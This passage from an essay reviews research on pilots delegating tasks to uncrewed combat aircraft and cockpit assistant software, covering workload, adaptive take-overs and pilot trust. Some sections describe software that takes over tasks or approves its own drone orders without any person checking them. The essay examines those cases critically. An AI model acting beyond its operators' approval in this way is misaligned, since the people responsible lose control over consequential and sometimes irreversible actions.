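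In the master's thesis *Human Performance Modeling*, Andrews (2020) used the model to compare different kinds of orders. A pilot could steer each drone with commands such as "turn left 45 degrees", set a goal such as intercepting a target, or tell the drones to attack and leave the tactics to them.

| How the pilot commands the drones | Time per order | Average workload | Enemy aircraft left, out of four |
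|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | None | 33.8 | 3.8 |
| Steering | 40 seconds | 43.2 | 2.5 |
| Setting a goal | 10 seconds | 42.7 | 1.8 |
| Ordering an attack | 5 seconds | 42.2 | 1.4 |
| A mix of orders, while the pilot stays out of the fight | Varies | 19.8 | 1.9 |

Cutting the time needed to give an order from 40 seconds to 5 lowered the pilot's average workload by only about one point. The mission went much better because the pilot could give more orders, but the pilot was almost as busy. In the model, the pilot gives an order and then watches the drone carry it out. Andrews assumed that watching takes the same amount of thought at every level of delegation, and that it takes only slightly less looking when the drone decides more for itself.

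If pilots really do watch that closely, shorter orders will reduce their workload only slightly. Workload should fall further if they look away, as the Munich pilots apparently did, but they will also know less about what is happening. The model's results can't show which case is more realistic, because the amount of watching is one of its assumptions.

Workload was lowest when the pilot used a mix of orders and left the fighting to the drones. The large drop almost certainly comes from having one less job to do, because when the pilot fought and used a mix of orders, average workload was 42.3, about the same as with the other methods. Andrews nevertheless cites the low workload as one reason to recommend drones that accept a mix of orders.

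### Better results for the same effort

An experiment with US Army aviators produced a similar pattern, though without drones. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 aviators used a computer-based laboratory test battery that required them to watch system gauges, answer radio messages, keep a marker on a target and manage resources at the same time. Each did four trials of about five minutes.

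Software could take over any of the four jobs. The aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt when their performance slipped. The software was 70% or 90% reliable, depending on the trial.

The task score rose by an average of 1.06 points for each additional 10% of the time that automation was on, but perceived workload didn't change. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the pilots kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well, so they replaced the effort of doing a task with the effort of checking it.

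That explanation fits the Air Force model, but this experiment doesn't prove it. The aviators decided when to use the automation, and they accepted more of its prompts when their workload was high. If people use automation mainly when they are struggling, it can lower their workload even if heavy use never coincides with low workload. To separate these effects, researchers would have to control when the automation was on.

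A test battery also differs from a cockpit in how often a task needs attention. Keeping a marker on a target needs it constantly, whereas an aircraft on a reconnaissance task may need none for several minutes. Delegating a task like reconnaissance could therefore save a pilot more effort than the test suggests, provided the pilot is willing to leave the aircraft alone.

### Too much information for one person

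Giving fewer orders won't help a pilot much if each uncrewed aircraft sends back more information to look at. General Cropsey told a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", and that operators already face an overwhelming mental load. Trevithick reports that Cropsey was concerned about pilots who have to decide where to point a sensor and what to shoot while receiving information from a huge number of sensors.

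This is a warning from a senior official, not a measurement, but it points to a source of workload that fan-out and most simulator studies largely miss. Four CCAs might carry out their tasks without a single correction and still report dozens of possible targets. The pilot must then either pick out the ones that matter from a display that shows them all, or depend on software to do so.

An old way to reduce the pilot's workload is to add a second crew member, who could run the drones while the pilot flies. McMullen and Grass argue that their results show the value of doing this. The Air Force Institute of Technology model somewhat supports dividing the work, since workload fell by more than half when the pilot stopped fighting and concentrated on flying and commanding the drones.

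Some aircraft designers have returned to two-seat fighters. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article from a NATO air power centre, cites a two-seat version of China's J-20 stealth fighter and Russian plans for a two-seat Su-75. It suggests that next-generation fighters may benefit from a weapons systems officer, but says the reasons for the new two-seat designs remain unclear.

McMullen and Grass note that moving to single-seat fighters saves money and puts fewer lives at risk. Two crew members also have to talk to each other, which the Air Force model suggests is a burden at the busiest moments. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare one and two crew members on the same mission with the same uncrewed aircraft.

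Pilots commanding the first CCAs will fly alone, because the F-22 and the F-35 have only one seat. They will need either CCAs that take less work to command or cockpit software that can detect when they are overloaded and take over some of their tasks.

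## Should the automation step in when the crew is overloaded?

An associate system is software that monitors the crew's work and helps without being asked. The Munich institute has built one for a two-seat transport helicopter that flies with three reconnaissance drones. One pilot flies the helicopter. The other, the commander, plans the mission and gives the drones their tasks, which means following events in several places at once. This leaves the commander less attention for the helicopter, so the flying pilot has to do more of the cockpit work.

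The designers' basic rule is that the software should leave the crew alone for as long as possible, so it has to determine when the crew needs help.

### From a glance to an intervention

The system starts from a task model, a machine-readable description of everything the crew might have to do, from planning the mission to switching off the landing lights. The model records how long each task takes, which tasks belong together and how demanding each one is for a pilot.

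The software infers what each pilot is doing by combining button presses, control movements, speech and gaze direction. For instance, a pilot who looks at the helicopter's symbol on the map is probably checking where the helicopter is.

The software then estimates how demanding those activities are. Each task has eight scores. Six cover spatial and verbal information that the pilot has to see, hear or think about, and two cover responses by hand and by voice. When a pilot does several tasks at once, the software combines their scores and accounts for conflicts between tasks that need the same mental resource. For example, reading a map while steering by eye is harder than reading it while listening to the radio.

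A heart sensor might show that a pilot is under strain, but this method also shows which tasks are responsible, so the software can select which ones to take over. However, the method scores only the tasks, so a fresh pilot and an exhausted one doing the same things would get much the same estimate.

The software also predicts workload by breaking the mission plan into small tasks, placing them on a timeline and repeating the calculation for each future moment. If the total goes above a set threshold, it registers a workload peak and can act before the pilot gets there. It can react to a missile site or an equipment failure only once one appears.

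A predicted workload peak, an overdue task or a sudden threat can trigger help from the automation. The amount of help depends on the software's assessment of the crew.

| What the software concludes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The crew is already dealing with the problem | Nothing |
| The crew could deal with it but isn't doing so | Shows a message and highlights the problem on the display |
| The crew can't fit it in with their other tasks | Offers a solution at the press of a button, or automates more of the work |
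| The crew can't fit it in, and the risk is high | Takes over the task |

Pilots can accept a solution with a button on the control stick or on the display, so they don't have to reach for the screen. When the system takes over a task, a synthetic voice announces it and the display adds the task to a list.

The software can treat a deliberate choice as a forgotten task if its task model doesn't allow for the exception. For example, a crew landing near enemy troops may leave the lights off on purpose, or a commander may hold a drone back for later.

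### The forgotten reconnaissance task

In one simulated mission, the commander was busy with one drone's search of part of the route and forgot to send another drone to search the next leg, so the helicopter was about to fly over unchecked ground. The associate system detected the missing task and predicted that planning it during the current search would overload the commander.

The associate system first raised the planning agent's level of automation, so that the agent proposed the missing task unprompted. Because the matter was urgent, the system then accepted the proposal itself. The commander later rated this as very helpful and appropriate.

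One program wrote the order and another approved it, so a drone received a task that no person had checked. This is easy to defend for a reconnaissance drone, where a wrong order mostly wastes time, but it would be much harder to defend for an aircraft about to fire a weapon.

In another case, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off with enemy troops approaching from the south. The flying pilot was controlling a difficult climb while checking the map, and had not finished the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The system completed the checklist automatically. The pilot gave it 6 out of 7 for support but 5 out of 7 for how clear its actions were.

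The researchers also report that the system prevented the loss of a helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. These cases show that an associate system can catch serious mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes the crew would have caught in time or whether a high workload had caused them.

When the researchers went through 45 interventions with the crews, the pilots judged 87% useful but clearly understood what kind of help they were getting in only 78%. In an emergency, a pilot who doesn't understand why a setting has changed may spend time finding out, or change it back.

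### What does it mean when pilots accept a plan?

Schmitt, Brand and colleagues presented a trial of the complete system at a NATO symposium in 2018. Eight military helicopter pilots flew in four crews of two. After two days of training, each crew completed five missions with three drones.

Threats appeared without warning on the helicopter's route 25 times, and the pilots accepted the software's proposed solution 18 times. When the mission objective changed in flight, the software proposed a new helicopter route and new drone tasks together, and the pilots accepted in 18 of 20 cases. The crews spent more than 90% of their flight time above ground confirmed clear.

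The study had no comparison condition, so we can't tell how much of this success came from the software. Pilots may also have accepted a plan without thinking it was good, because a mediocre plan that is ready now can easily be better than spending two minutes on a good one. Their alternative was to draw a route and reassign the drones by hand, perhaps while flying towards a threat.

The planning agent was designed around this kind of choice. It looks for an adequate plan, not necessarily the best one, following the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people stop searching once they find something good enough. A pilot's acceptance therefore shows that the plan was good enough for someone in a hurry.

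The pilots ignored or rejected every proposal the software made during planning on the ground. It normally stayed silent at this stage, but in six of the 20 missions it detected a high workload and offered proposals. Most pilots said they preferred to make the initial plan without interruptions. This is good evidence that they were not pressing "accept" out of habit. It also suggests that they wanted to do their own planning and gave it up mainly when they were short of time.

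Pilots accepted 90% of the large proposals that followed a change of objective and 72% of those about a single threat. With so few cases, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. If the gap is real, it is slightly worrying, because a proposal that covers a new route and several drone tasks takes longer to check. Pilots may have accepted the large proposals more often because they were more valuable, or because replacing them would have been more work.

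After a change of objective, the crew was usually carrying out a plan that the machine had made. The commander had approved it and could still alter it, but a commander can approve a route without having thought through why it goes around one side of a hill. Pilots complained that some proposals were hard to understand, especially when they concerned something outside the visible part of the map.

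The 90% figure for flying above confirmed ground is more informative than the acceptance rates because it describes what happened in the mission. But the software kept proposing reconnaissance of the route, and sometimes ordered it, so the figure is a result for the crew and the software together. To separate their contributions, researchers would have to run the same missions with the associate system switched off, then ask the crews in both conditions to explain their plans.

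### Faster answers, vaguer pictures

Roth and Schulte compared different amounts of help in their 2022 study of drones that other users could ask to borrow. Ten military helicopter pilots each flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes with three drones and had to fit each request into their own plan.

In some missions the pilots did this by hand. In others, the planning agent either offered a range of workable solutions without ranking them or proposed the one it rated best. Once in each mission, the simulation stopped without warning. The pilots then had to mark each drone's position on an empty map and draw an area around the mark to show how unsure they were of it.

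| Help from the planning agent | Average response time | Workload, from 0 to 6 | Error in drone positions, compared with no help | Area of uncertainty, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 seconds | 2.05 | – | – |
| Several solutions | 17.9 seconds | 2.30 | 3% smaller | 21% smaller |
| One proposed solution | 16.7 seconds | 1.80 | 25% larger | 30% larger |

A single proposal made the work quickest and easiest, but left the pilots with the poorest idea of where their drones were. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a solution better when they have had to choose it. A pilot has to think about where all the drones are to compare three ways of lending one out, but can approve a single proposal without doing so.

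The list of solutions produced about 85% of the time saving with no loss of awareness. It also produced the highest workload, because pilots kept switching between options and had to take in a new picture each time. Designers who care most about the pilot's understanding might accept the extra workload in a quiet phase of the mission, but are unlikely to when the crew is already overloaded.

These differences are only trends. Roth and Schulte state that their results are not significant, although they later call some of the differences significant. The workload gaps are also small, at no more than half a point on a 0-to-6 scale.

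The pilots who received a single proposal drew larger areas of uncertainty, so they seem to have realised that they knew less. This is reassuring, because a pilot who knows they have only a vague idea of a drone's position can check the map before relying on that idea.

Older research on levels of automation found the same loss of awareness. According to Johnson (2025), it also found that more automation makes it harder for people to recover when the automation fails. Roth and Schulte measured awareness but not recovery. If the trend they found is real, the loss of awareness would matter when a borrowed drone failed to come back and the pilot had to replan without knowing where the other two were.

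### Hints, proposals and take-overs in a fighter

A single-seat fighter has no second pilot to notice what the first misses. In Heilemann and Schulte's 2020 trial, eight German Air Force pilots flew three missions each, and the software's level of help stayed the same throughout a mission.

When a missile site appeared, a hint showed the pilot only that a task was missing. A simplification also identified the most suitable aircraft and showed the new task in yellow on the timeline, ready for the pilot to accept. In a take-over, the software assigned the task at once, and the pilot could press "decline" to restore the old plan.

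The pilots welcomed stronger help under threat, but it had little or no effect on their workload ratings. Hints raised workload in those situations. The pilots had usually seen the missile site already, so they had to dismiss the hint while organising an attack.

These ratings are weak evidence either way. The pilots gave them while watching replays, and rated each situation both with and without help. Since every mission included some form of help, the ratings for having no help were largely guesses.

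When a missile site threatened the pilot's own jet and the software gave only a hint, the pilots made evasive manoeuvres before ordering an attack on the site. They gave the order much later than when the site threatened a target or an uncrewed aircraft. This was also the only situation in which they found a take-over more appropriate than a simplification. That preference wasn't statistically significant, but it makes sense because this is when a pilot is least able to press a button.

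Pilots liked take-overs less when only the route, the target or an uncrewed aircraft was at risk. The software had been set up to respond wrongly to threats to the route by attacking sites that the rules told pilots to fly around. Pilots were surprisingly forgiving of this error, perhaps because they could reverse it with a single press.

### Who should decide when the software helps?

An associate system changes its level of help automatically, which engineers call adaptive automation. In adaptable automation, the pilot changes the level, as the Munich fighter pilots do when they choose between delegating a whole task and fixing its start time. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* that adjusting the automation is itself a task, and that the pilots who most need to do it have the least time for it.

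Adaptive automation avoids that problem but can be hard to predict. According to *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (2018), people may struggle to form a stable idea of how software will act if it keeps changing its behaviour. Pilots who evaluated designs for *Human Performance Risks and Benefits of Adaptive Systems on the Flight Deck* saw little difference between adaptive and ordinary automation when the adaptive system's rules were simple and obvious. They saw more risk when the rules were so complex and opaque that the system seemed unpredictable. By that standard, a threshold calculated from eight scores per task would be hard for a pilot to anticipate.

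As a compromise, the software can detect the overload and the pilot can agree to the help. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025) with 24 US Army aviators, who did several simple cockpit tasks at once on a computer. A model of their workload determined when automation should take over a task. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to hand the task over, and in others the software took it over automatically.

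The aviators understood the situation better when they had the choice, and the effect was large. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching a task it was handling. This supports the order of steps in the Munich system, which offers a solution at the press of a button before it takes over any task.

In half of the experiment's sessions, the display explained what the automation was doing and why. These explanations raised the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding. Munich's helicopter pilots, by contrast, had asked for more transparency. Both findings can be true, since a pilot may want an explanation for a surprising change of route but not for every small adjustment. The researchers recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight.

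Watching gauges on a computer is very different from directing drones in combat, and a wrong take-over in the gauge task has almost no consequences. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. Participants flew strike missions in a simulated Rafale fighter with no assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI system that recommended when to let it take control.

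| Assistance | Performance score | Missed strikes | Workload out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot that the pilot switches on | 81% | 13% | 13.4 |
| AI that recommends a take-over | 89% | 8% | 12.6 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that letting the AI allocate control dynamically improves performance and lowers workload, but their design can't support that. Everyone flew the conditions in the same order, starting without assistance and ending with the AI, and then repeated the sequence, so practice favoured the AI. The AI could also do more than the autopilot, including flying to the next goal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who starts the help from the effect of how much help there is.

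The paper doesn't report the number of participants, but its averages appear to come from eight flights per condition. Each person flew every condition twice, so there were probably only four participants. Even if the results are taken at face value, most of the improvement came with the autopilot that the pilots controlled themselves.

Earlier drone research also favoured having the automation ask for consent. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues describe work by Ruff and colleagues from 2002 in which performance improved most when the software asked before acting. Manual control did not ease people's workload, while full automation left them too uninvolved in decision-making to intervene well.

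Some newer designs let the software and the pilot share the choice of who does each task. In mid-2025, DLR tested a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator (DLR, 2025). The display can assign tasks to the pilot or the software according to how well the pilot is currently performing. Pilots can change an assignment they disagree with, or leave it as it is if they have no time.

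Designers also disagree about which tasks software should be free to take. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, limit their system to non-critical support tasks, where a mistake does little harm. The Munich associate system takes over only in high-risk situations, where doing nothing could be disastrous. Both rules are reasonable, and the better choice depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the crew can undo what it does. By that standard, software could easily be allowed to lower the landing gear before touchdown, but not to launch an attack on a missile site, because the crew can't usefully decline once the weapon has been fired.

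The software also has to assess the crew correctly to choose the right amount of help, and engineers are still working on this. The 2025 entries in the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Publikationen* include tests of software that recognises a pilot's activity and software that infers a helicopter pilot's intent. A fighter pilot may be harder to assess than a helicopter crew because one person does everything and says little aloud.

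Pilots could make part of the decision before take-off. The standing rules that Dudek proposed for choosing aircraft could also cover interventions. A pilot might let the software send a jamming aircraft without approval when a missile radar locks on to the fighter, but require approval before it moves anything else. The software would still react faster than an overloaded pilot, and the pilot would know in advance what it would do.

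## Why do pilots hand over some tasks and keep others?

Pilots can set rules before take-off for which tasks the software may do alone. In the 2021 Munich experiment, pilots readily let software coordinate several aircraft, but some took back tasks that it had assigned to their own jets. In the best behavioural evidence so far, from US Army aviators, a questionnaire about trust did not predict such choices.

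### What aviators do and what they say

Ranes and colleagues (2025) gave 17 aviators four cockpit tasks to do at once and software that could take over any of them. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about how readily they trust automation in general, and after each trial they answered 12 more about the software they had just used. Those who trusted automation more in general also gave this software higher scores. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted its prompts.

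The type of job did make a difference. Seventeen aviators flew four trials each, so there were 68 opportunities to delegate each job.

| Job | Trials in which the aviator delegated it unprompted, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 |
| Keeping a marker on a target | 51 |
| Answering radio messages | 25 |
| Watching system gauges | 24 |

The top two jobs need constant attention, whereas radio messages need only an occasional response. Handing over a continuous job frees more attention. Automating an occasional one may take more effort than doing it, because the pilot has to switch on the automation and check it. By the same reasoning, fighter pilots should be glad to hand over flying an uncrewed aircraft but more reluctant to hand over an occasional decision, such as which of two vehicles to attack. The experiment can't confirm this, because none of its jobs involved a decision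 with serious consequences.

Aviators instead accepted prompts because of their workload. They rated it 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't, and the type of job made no significant difference. The Munich helicopter crews seem to have behaved similarly, giving up their own planning mainly when they were short of time.

The aviators also left automation on longer when they had chosen it themselves than when they had followed a prompt. Ranes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a sense of control matters, but the difference could have more mundane causes. A prompt appeared only after performance had slipped, so prompted automation may have had less of the five-minute trial left. The aviators also mostly chose automation for the two continuous jobs, which gave them little reason to switch it off.

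Trust may still have an effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation between general trust and behaviour has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. The stakes were also low, since the worst that could happen to anyone was a low score. Still, the pilots used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so their behaviour didn't clearly follow either the software's quality or their stated trust. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability.

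Trust was linked to a preference for automation at some stages of a mission in a study of drone operators by NASA and three universities. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten people with drone-flying experience videos of 6 or 12 delivery drones at five stages of a mission. For each stage, the operators marked their preference on a slider from 0 (manual control only) to 100 (automation only). Average ratings ranged from 66 for the delivery itself to 84 for departure and the flight out. Operators with more trust preferred more automation for departure, delivery and return, but not for the two planning stages. Neither workload nor self-confidence predicted their preferences.

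These operators never had to run the drones. They reported their trust and their preferences in the same session, so anyone optimistic about automation would probably have scored high on both. In the Army experiment, too, scores on one trust questionnaire predicted scores on the other, but neither predicted what people did. The NASA analysis treats each operator's two ratings of a stage as if they came from different people, which makes the links look more certain than they are.

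The operators said they would hand over work that was slow, repetitive or not critical, and keep work when they thought a person would be safer or know more about the mission. For planning before departure, they leaned towards letting the automation do the work (70 on the slider) but had no preference about who should decide who does it (51.5). So some operators will let automation do a task without letting it assign the task, which is close to what delegation means in a cockpit. The pattern reversed for the delivery stage, where they were more willing to let the automation decide who does the work (77) than to let it do the work (66).

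Pilots' preferences can also change with practice. At the AFA panel in February 2026, Colonel Helfrich said that pilots new to the CCA interface wanted all the information and control over every detail. They asked for less after seeing the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, and especially once they had more demanding work of their own. Because familiarity and workload rose together, we can't tell from his account which one led them to ask for less. The Army results suggest that workload alone would have had some effect.

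### What pilots expect of a wingman

A wingman flies another aircraft in the formation and follows the flight lead's plan. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter tactics instructor, calls the wings on a pilot's chest "a sign of trust" in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* (2025). The wings show that the wearer has completed an established training course and will behave in a standard, predictable way.

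Flight leads depend on those standards because they can't explain everything. Mike Benitez, who flew in the back seat of the F-15E and now works for Shield AI, says on the Mitchell Institute podcast episode *CCA and Pilots* (2025) that a briefing lasts about an hour. That is too short to cover the whole mission, so wingmen follow the standards for anything the lead leaves out. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot, points out in the same episode that even a simple order to join up at a certain point also means starting the engine, taxiing, taking off and not crashing. People fill in these steps themselves, but engineers have to build them into a machine.

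After landing, the crews hold a debrief to find where the flight differed from the plan and why. Benitez sorts a wingman's errors into perception (not noticing the threat), decision (misjudging it) and action (judging it correctly but then doing the wrong thing). The crews may also find that the wingman was right to leave the plan, or that the plan was bad.

A machine can probably match a human wingman on consistency. It doesn't get tired, and developers can test it in far more situations than any student pilot will fly. A U.S. Naval Institute article proposes that the Navy qualify software as it qualifies people, for a particular aircraft and mission. An F/A-18 pilot isn't automatically qualified to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft, and software that refuels jets well would have to qualify again before it carried out attacks.

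But a human wingman is the same person from one week to the next, while an uncrewed aircraft could change overnight if suppliers deliver new software as fast as Lieutenant Colonel Jensen hopes. Part of the aircraft's good record would then come from an earlier version, so pilots would have to either trust the testing of each update or build up experience again.

The debrief is harder to reproduce, partly because it is difficult to find out afterwards why a machine acted as it did. O'Mara adds that an instructor who corrects a wingman today can be fairly confident that the wingman will remember tomorrow, but it isn't clear that engineers can correct the software as quickly and accurately. If they can, one debrief could improve every aircraft that runs the same software, though a bad correction would also spread to all of them.

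The pilot who commands a CCA has to rely on it, and so do other crews. Jensen gave the AFA panel the example of a strike with 150 aircraft, in which every crew must trust the uncrewed ones to stay in their assigned block of airspace. A pilot who worries about a collision is unlikely to want to discuss tactics, and in 2025, according to TWZ, a US Marine Corps aviation officer said that just keeping such drones from colliding with crewed aircraft was still a challenge.

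### Learning to fly with a machine

Jbeily thinks pilots will need to fly with real uncrewed aircraft before they trust them in combat. He compares this to how the Navy has pilots fire a real missile at a target drone, which builds comfort they can rely on in a fight. He accepts that much of the training has to be simulated, partly because a CCA on a mission may be dozens or even hundreds of miles away.

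A pilot who has watched a collaborative combat aircraft hold formation has learned little about how it will attack a missile site out of sight. But live flights show whether the simulator is accurate. Helfrich said that the mission software behaved in its first flights as it had in simulation, although his team was still learning to account for wind. If later flights also match the simulation, pilots can rely more on the hundreds of simulated runs.

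Benitez and O'Mara advise starting small. Benitez would begin with one pilot, one CCA and basic procedures such as getting to and from the training area, then add a second CCA. He warned against putting a new aircraft into a large exercise within days of its first flight. Trevithick reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (September 2026) that the first large exercise for the American CCAs would be Emerald Flag. An F-22 pilot first directed an FQ-44 in flight only in October, so very few fighter pilots can have much experience to base their trust on.

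The Naval Institute article proposes introducing pilots to uncrewed aircraft earlier, in flight school. Students first learn to fly as wingmen in the T-6, a propeller trainer, by following a steady lead aircraft. An autonomous aircraft flying a fixed circuit could be the lead, which might save instructors' flying hours and get students used to uncrewed aircraft. But students might draw the wrong conclusion from this training, because an aircraft's ability to repeat a circuit perfectly is no evidence of how well another aircraft would choose its own tactics.

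Pilots may get less practice with CCAs if the Air Force saves money by leaving the aircraft on the ground. Jensen counts it as an advantage that an autonomous aircraft needs no training flights to stay proficient, but the pilots who command it do. CCAs are also to belong to separate "autonomous fighter squadrons" and needn't take off from the same bases as the fighters. Jensen expects that dozens of people might deal with a single CCA in a day. A pilot may never know a particular CCA the way they know a colleague from their squadron, so they would have to base their trust on the software that all the aircraft share.

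### How test pilots came to trust a system that takes over

Most of these views come from people who work on CCAs or want to. A field study of an earlier system, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), provides better evidence on how military pilots come to trust automation. Auto-GCAS rolls the jet level and pulls up at 5 G when the pilot has only 1.5 seconds left to avoid hitting the ground. Although this isn't delegation, since the pilot doesn't hand anything over, the system takes control of the jet, which pilots guard closely.

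In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system before it went into regular service. The researchers, including staff from NASA and the Air Force, interviewed the pilots, gave them questionnaires, and observed them during test missions, at pilots' conferences and over meals.

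The system's timing strongly affected whether pilots accepted it. Test pilots helped set the 1.5 seconds by flying towards the ground and rating how anxious they felt about the time remaining. The designers wanted to avoid take-overs that pilots would consider unnecessary, and pilots said the system never acted sooner than they would have. About 64% of pilots were comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least experience of the system chose the lowest levels.

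Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's capability, both at first and later. They tended to trust the system too little at first and only slightly too little later. Test pilots learn this kind of scepticism in training. However, the pilots estimated the capability themselves, so the graph shows that their trust came closer to their own opinion of the system, but not whether that opinion was correct.

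Other people also affected the pilots' trust. Many pilots respected the engineers and managers behind the system, and this raised their trust in it before they had flown with it. They said they would more readily believe in a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. Rumours lowered trust. Some people had heard that the system didn't work, though none of the aircraft that had crashed was fitted with it, and some pilots thought they had flown it when they had flown something else. Pilots could easily make the same mistake with CCAs and blame the wrong product, because several companies' software can run behind the same interface.

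The researchers acknowledge that pilots who helped develop the system may have judged it too favorably, and that interviews can't prove what caused the pilots' trust. They also failed to recruit any pilots from abroad. A few of the American pilots speculated that pilots from air forces with strict ground control, or from more hierarchical cultures, would comply with automation more readily. The Munich trials are better evidence from outside the United States because they recorded what German pilots did. Some of those pilots overruled the software.

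### From flying to managing

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, expects pilots to act as "flight and mission commanders" who manage CCAs much as they would lead a crewed formation. That role would be largely familiar to experienced flight leads. It could be harder for new pilots, who normally fly as wingmen before they lead anyone but might have to lead CCAs from the start.

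O'Mara uses simple arithmetic to argue for managing. Suppose a pilot can cope with 15 things at once, and a sixteenth makes them do all of them badly. If a machine takes over five, the pilot has room for five more and can pay attention to the wider battle. He sees this as a continuation of what began with early autopilots in the 1920s. Pilots have handed over parts of flying since then and still consider themselves pilots.

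Some changes threaten pilots' identity more than others. In the essay *Synchronizing Change and Air Force Culture*, Byrnes (2020), a US Air Force major, describes an unspoken ranking in which the best students go to fighters and everyone else comes below them. Byrnes heard a general criticise the Air Force's rigid system for training pilots. When a colonel suggested retraining the crews of remotely piloted aircraft as fighter pilots, the general cited that system's limits as a reason not to. Yet Air Force medical researchers had found no appreciable cognitive difference between the pilots of remotely piloted and traditional aircraft.

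Byrnes predicted that fighter pilots would accept a robotic "loyal wingman" more easily than combat aircraft flown from remote cockpits, because a wingman keeps the crewed fighter in the central role. The CCA programme fits that prediction, but its existence doesn't prove that culture shaped it, because the design also has a practical justification: a nearby fighter needs only a short radio link.

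Confidence can also make pilots keep tasks. The test pilots in the Auto-GCAS study tended to say the system would help other fighter pilots, without mentioning themselves. Some people in the Air Force believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters responded by presenting the system as an improvement in combat as well as in safety. Zhang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Riley in which students who were confident in their own ability used an automated aid less. A fighter pilot who thinks help is for weaker pilots might likewise keep a task they don't have time to do properly.

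The same competitiveness can lead pilots to use automation more than its designers intended. Three of the 15 test pilots said that Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with it. Fighter pilots don't seem to oppose automation itself, but they care a great deal about whether it makes them better at fighting.

Pilots who expect to answer for a machine's mistakes also have a good reason to keep the decisions that could go badly wrong. In *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, researchers interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine teammate and would feel responsible for its behaviour. Jensen's unit similarly treats the CCAs' mission software as a student pilot that must learn to stay in its airspace before it gets harder work. This instructor role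 may suit pilots better than a manager's role because instructors are respected.

### Is reluctance just resistance to change?

Andrew Hunter, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, said that overcoming "cultural barriers" takes strong support from leaders, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*. The president of an autonomy company was blunter, telling Penney, "They just don't trust the systems." Both men needed pilots to accept the technology, one to deliver a programme and the other to sell a product, so neither was well placed to judge whether the pilots' reluctance was justified.

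Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, reported that pilots could be enthusiastic about the idea of CCAs and still doubt that the technology was real. One operator had seen great demonstrations but said that, as something to take to war, "they're not much farther along than PowerPoint". That was a fair description in 2022, before any of today's CCAs had flown. Penney blamed developers for focusing on taking the person out of the aircraft and neglecting how it would work with the people in other aircraft.

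Pilots also doubted that CCAs would make their jobs easier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early* (2022) reports that Penney's surveys found "great skepticism" about whether CCAs could join combat formations without creating new problems, but it doesn't give the number of pilots surveyed. Officials have since raised similar concerns. Jensen said in 2026 that the mental burden of managing other aircraft was still quite high, though he expected better autonomy to reduce it. That December, Trevithick reported General Cropsey's warning about data overload.

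If pilots' doubts about automation are reasonable, they should shrink as the evidence improves. The Auto-GCAS pilots trusted the system more after seeing it work, and the pilots who tried the CCA interface gave up control as they got used to it. A belief that crashes remove weak pilots is different, because no flight test could disprove it. Any fighter squadron probably has some of both attitudes. If officials attribute all distrust to culture, they will miss the pilots who have found a real fault.

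Age may also matter. The test pilots contrasted an older "fly-by-the-seat-of-your-pants" generation with a younger "Nintendo" one, and thought some older pilots, including those now in senior posts, would be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. This was their impression, and the researchers didn't measure it. If they are right, the people who decide which systems to buy may be more reluctant to trust them than the pilots who will use them.

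Penney recommends involving pilots from the beginning, so that engineers don't have to guess what a cockpit interface needs. But the Air Force has few pilots to spare, particularly from its newest fighters, so companies have hired reservists and former pilots of older jets instead. Penney accepts that such a pilot "is better than none", though they may not know current tactics. Jensen's unit now deals with the software suppliers almost every day, which is much closer to what Penney recommended.

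Helping to design the interface can increase pilots' trust in two ways. They may find faults early, so that the aircraft deserves more trust, or they may grow fond of something they helped to make, regardless of its quality. The second possibility matters because pilots listen to other pilots. A pilot who spent two years shaping the interface will be a persuasive advocate for it in the squadrons, but the Air Force would learn more by watching which tasks uninvolved pilots hand over.

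## Do pilots notice when an uncrewed aircraft or its advice is wrong?

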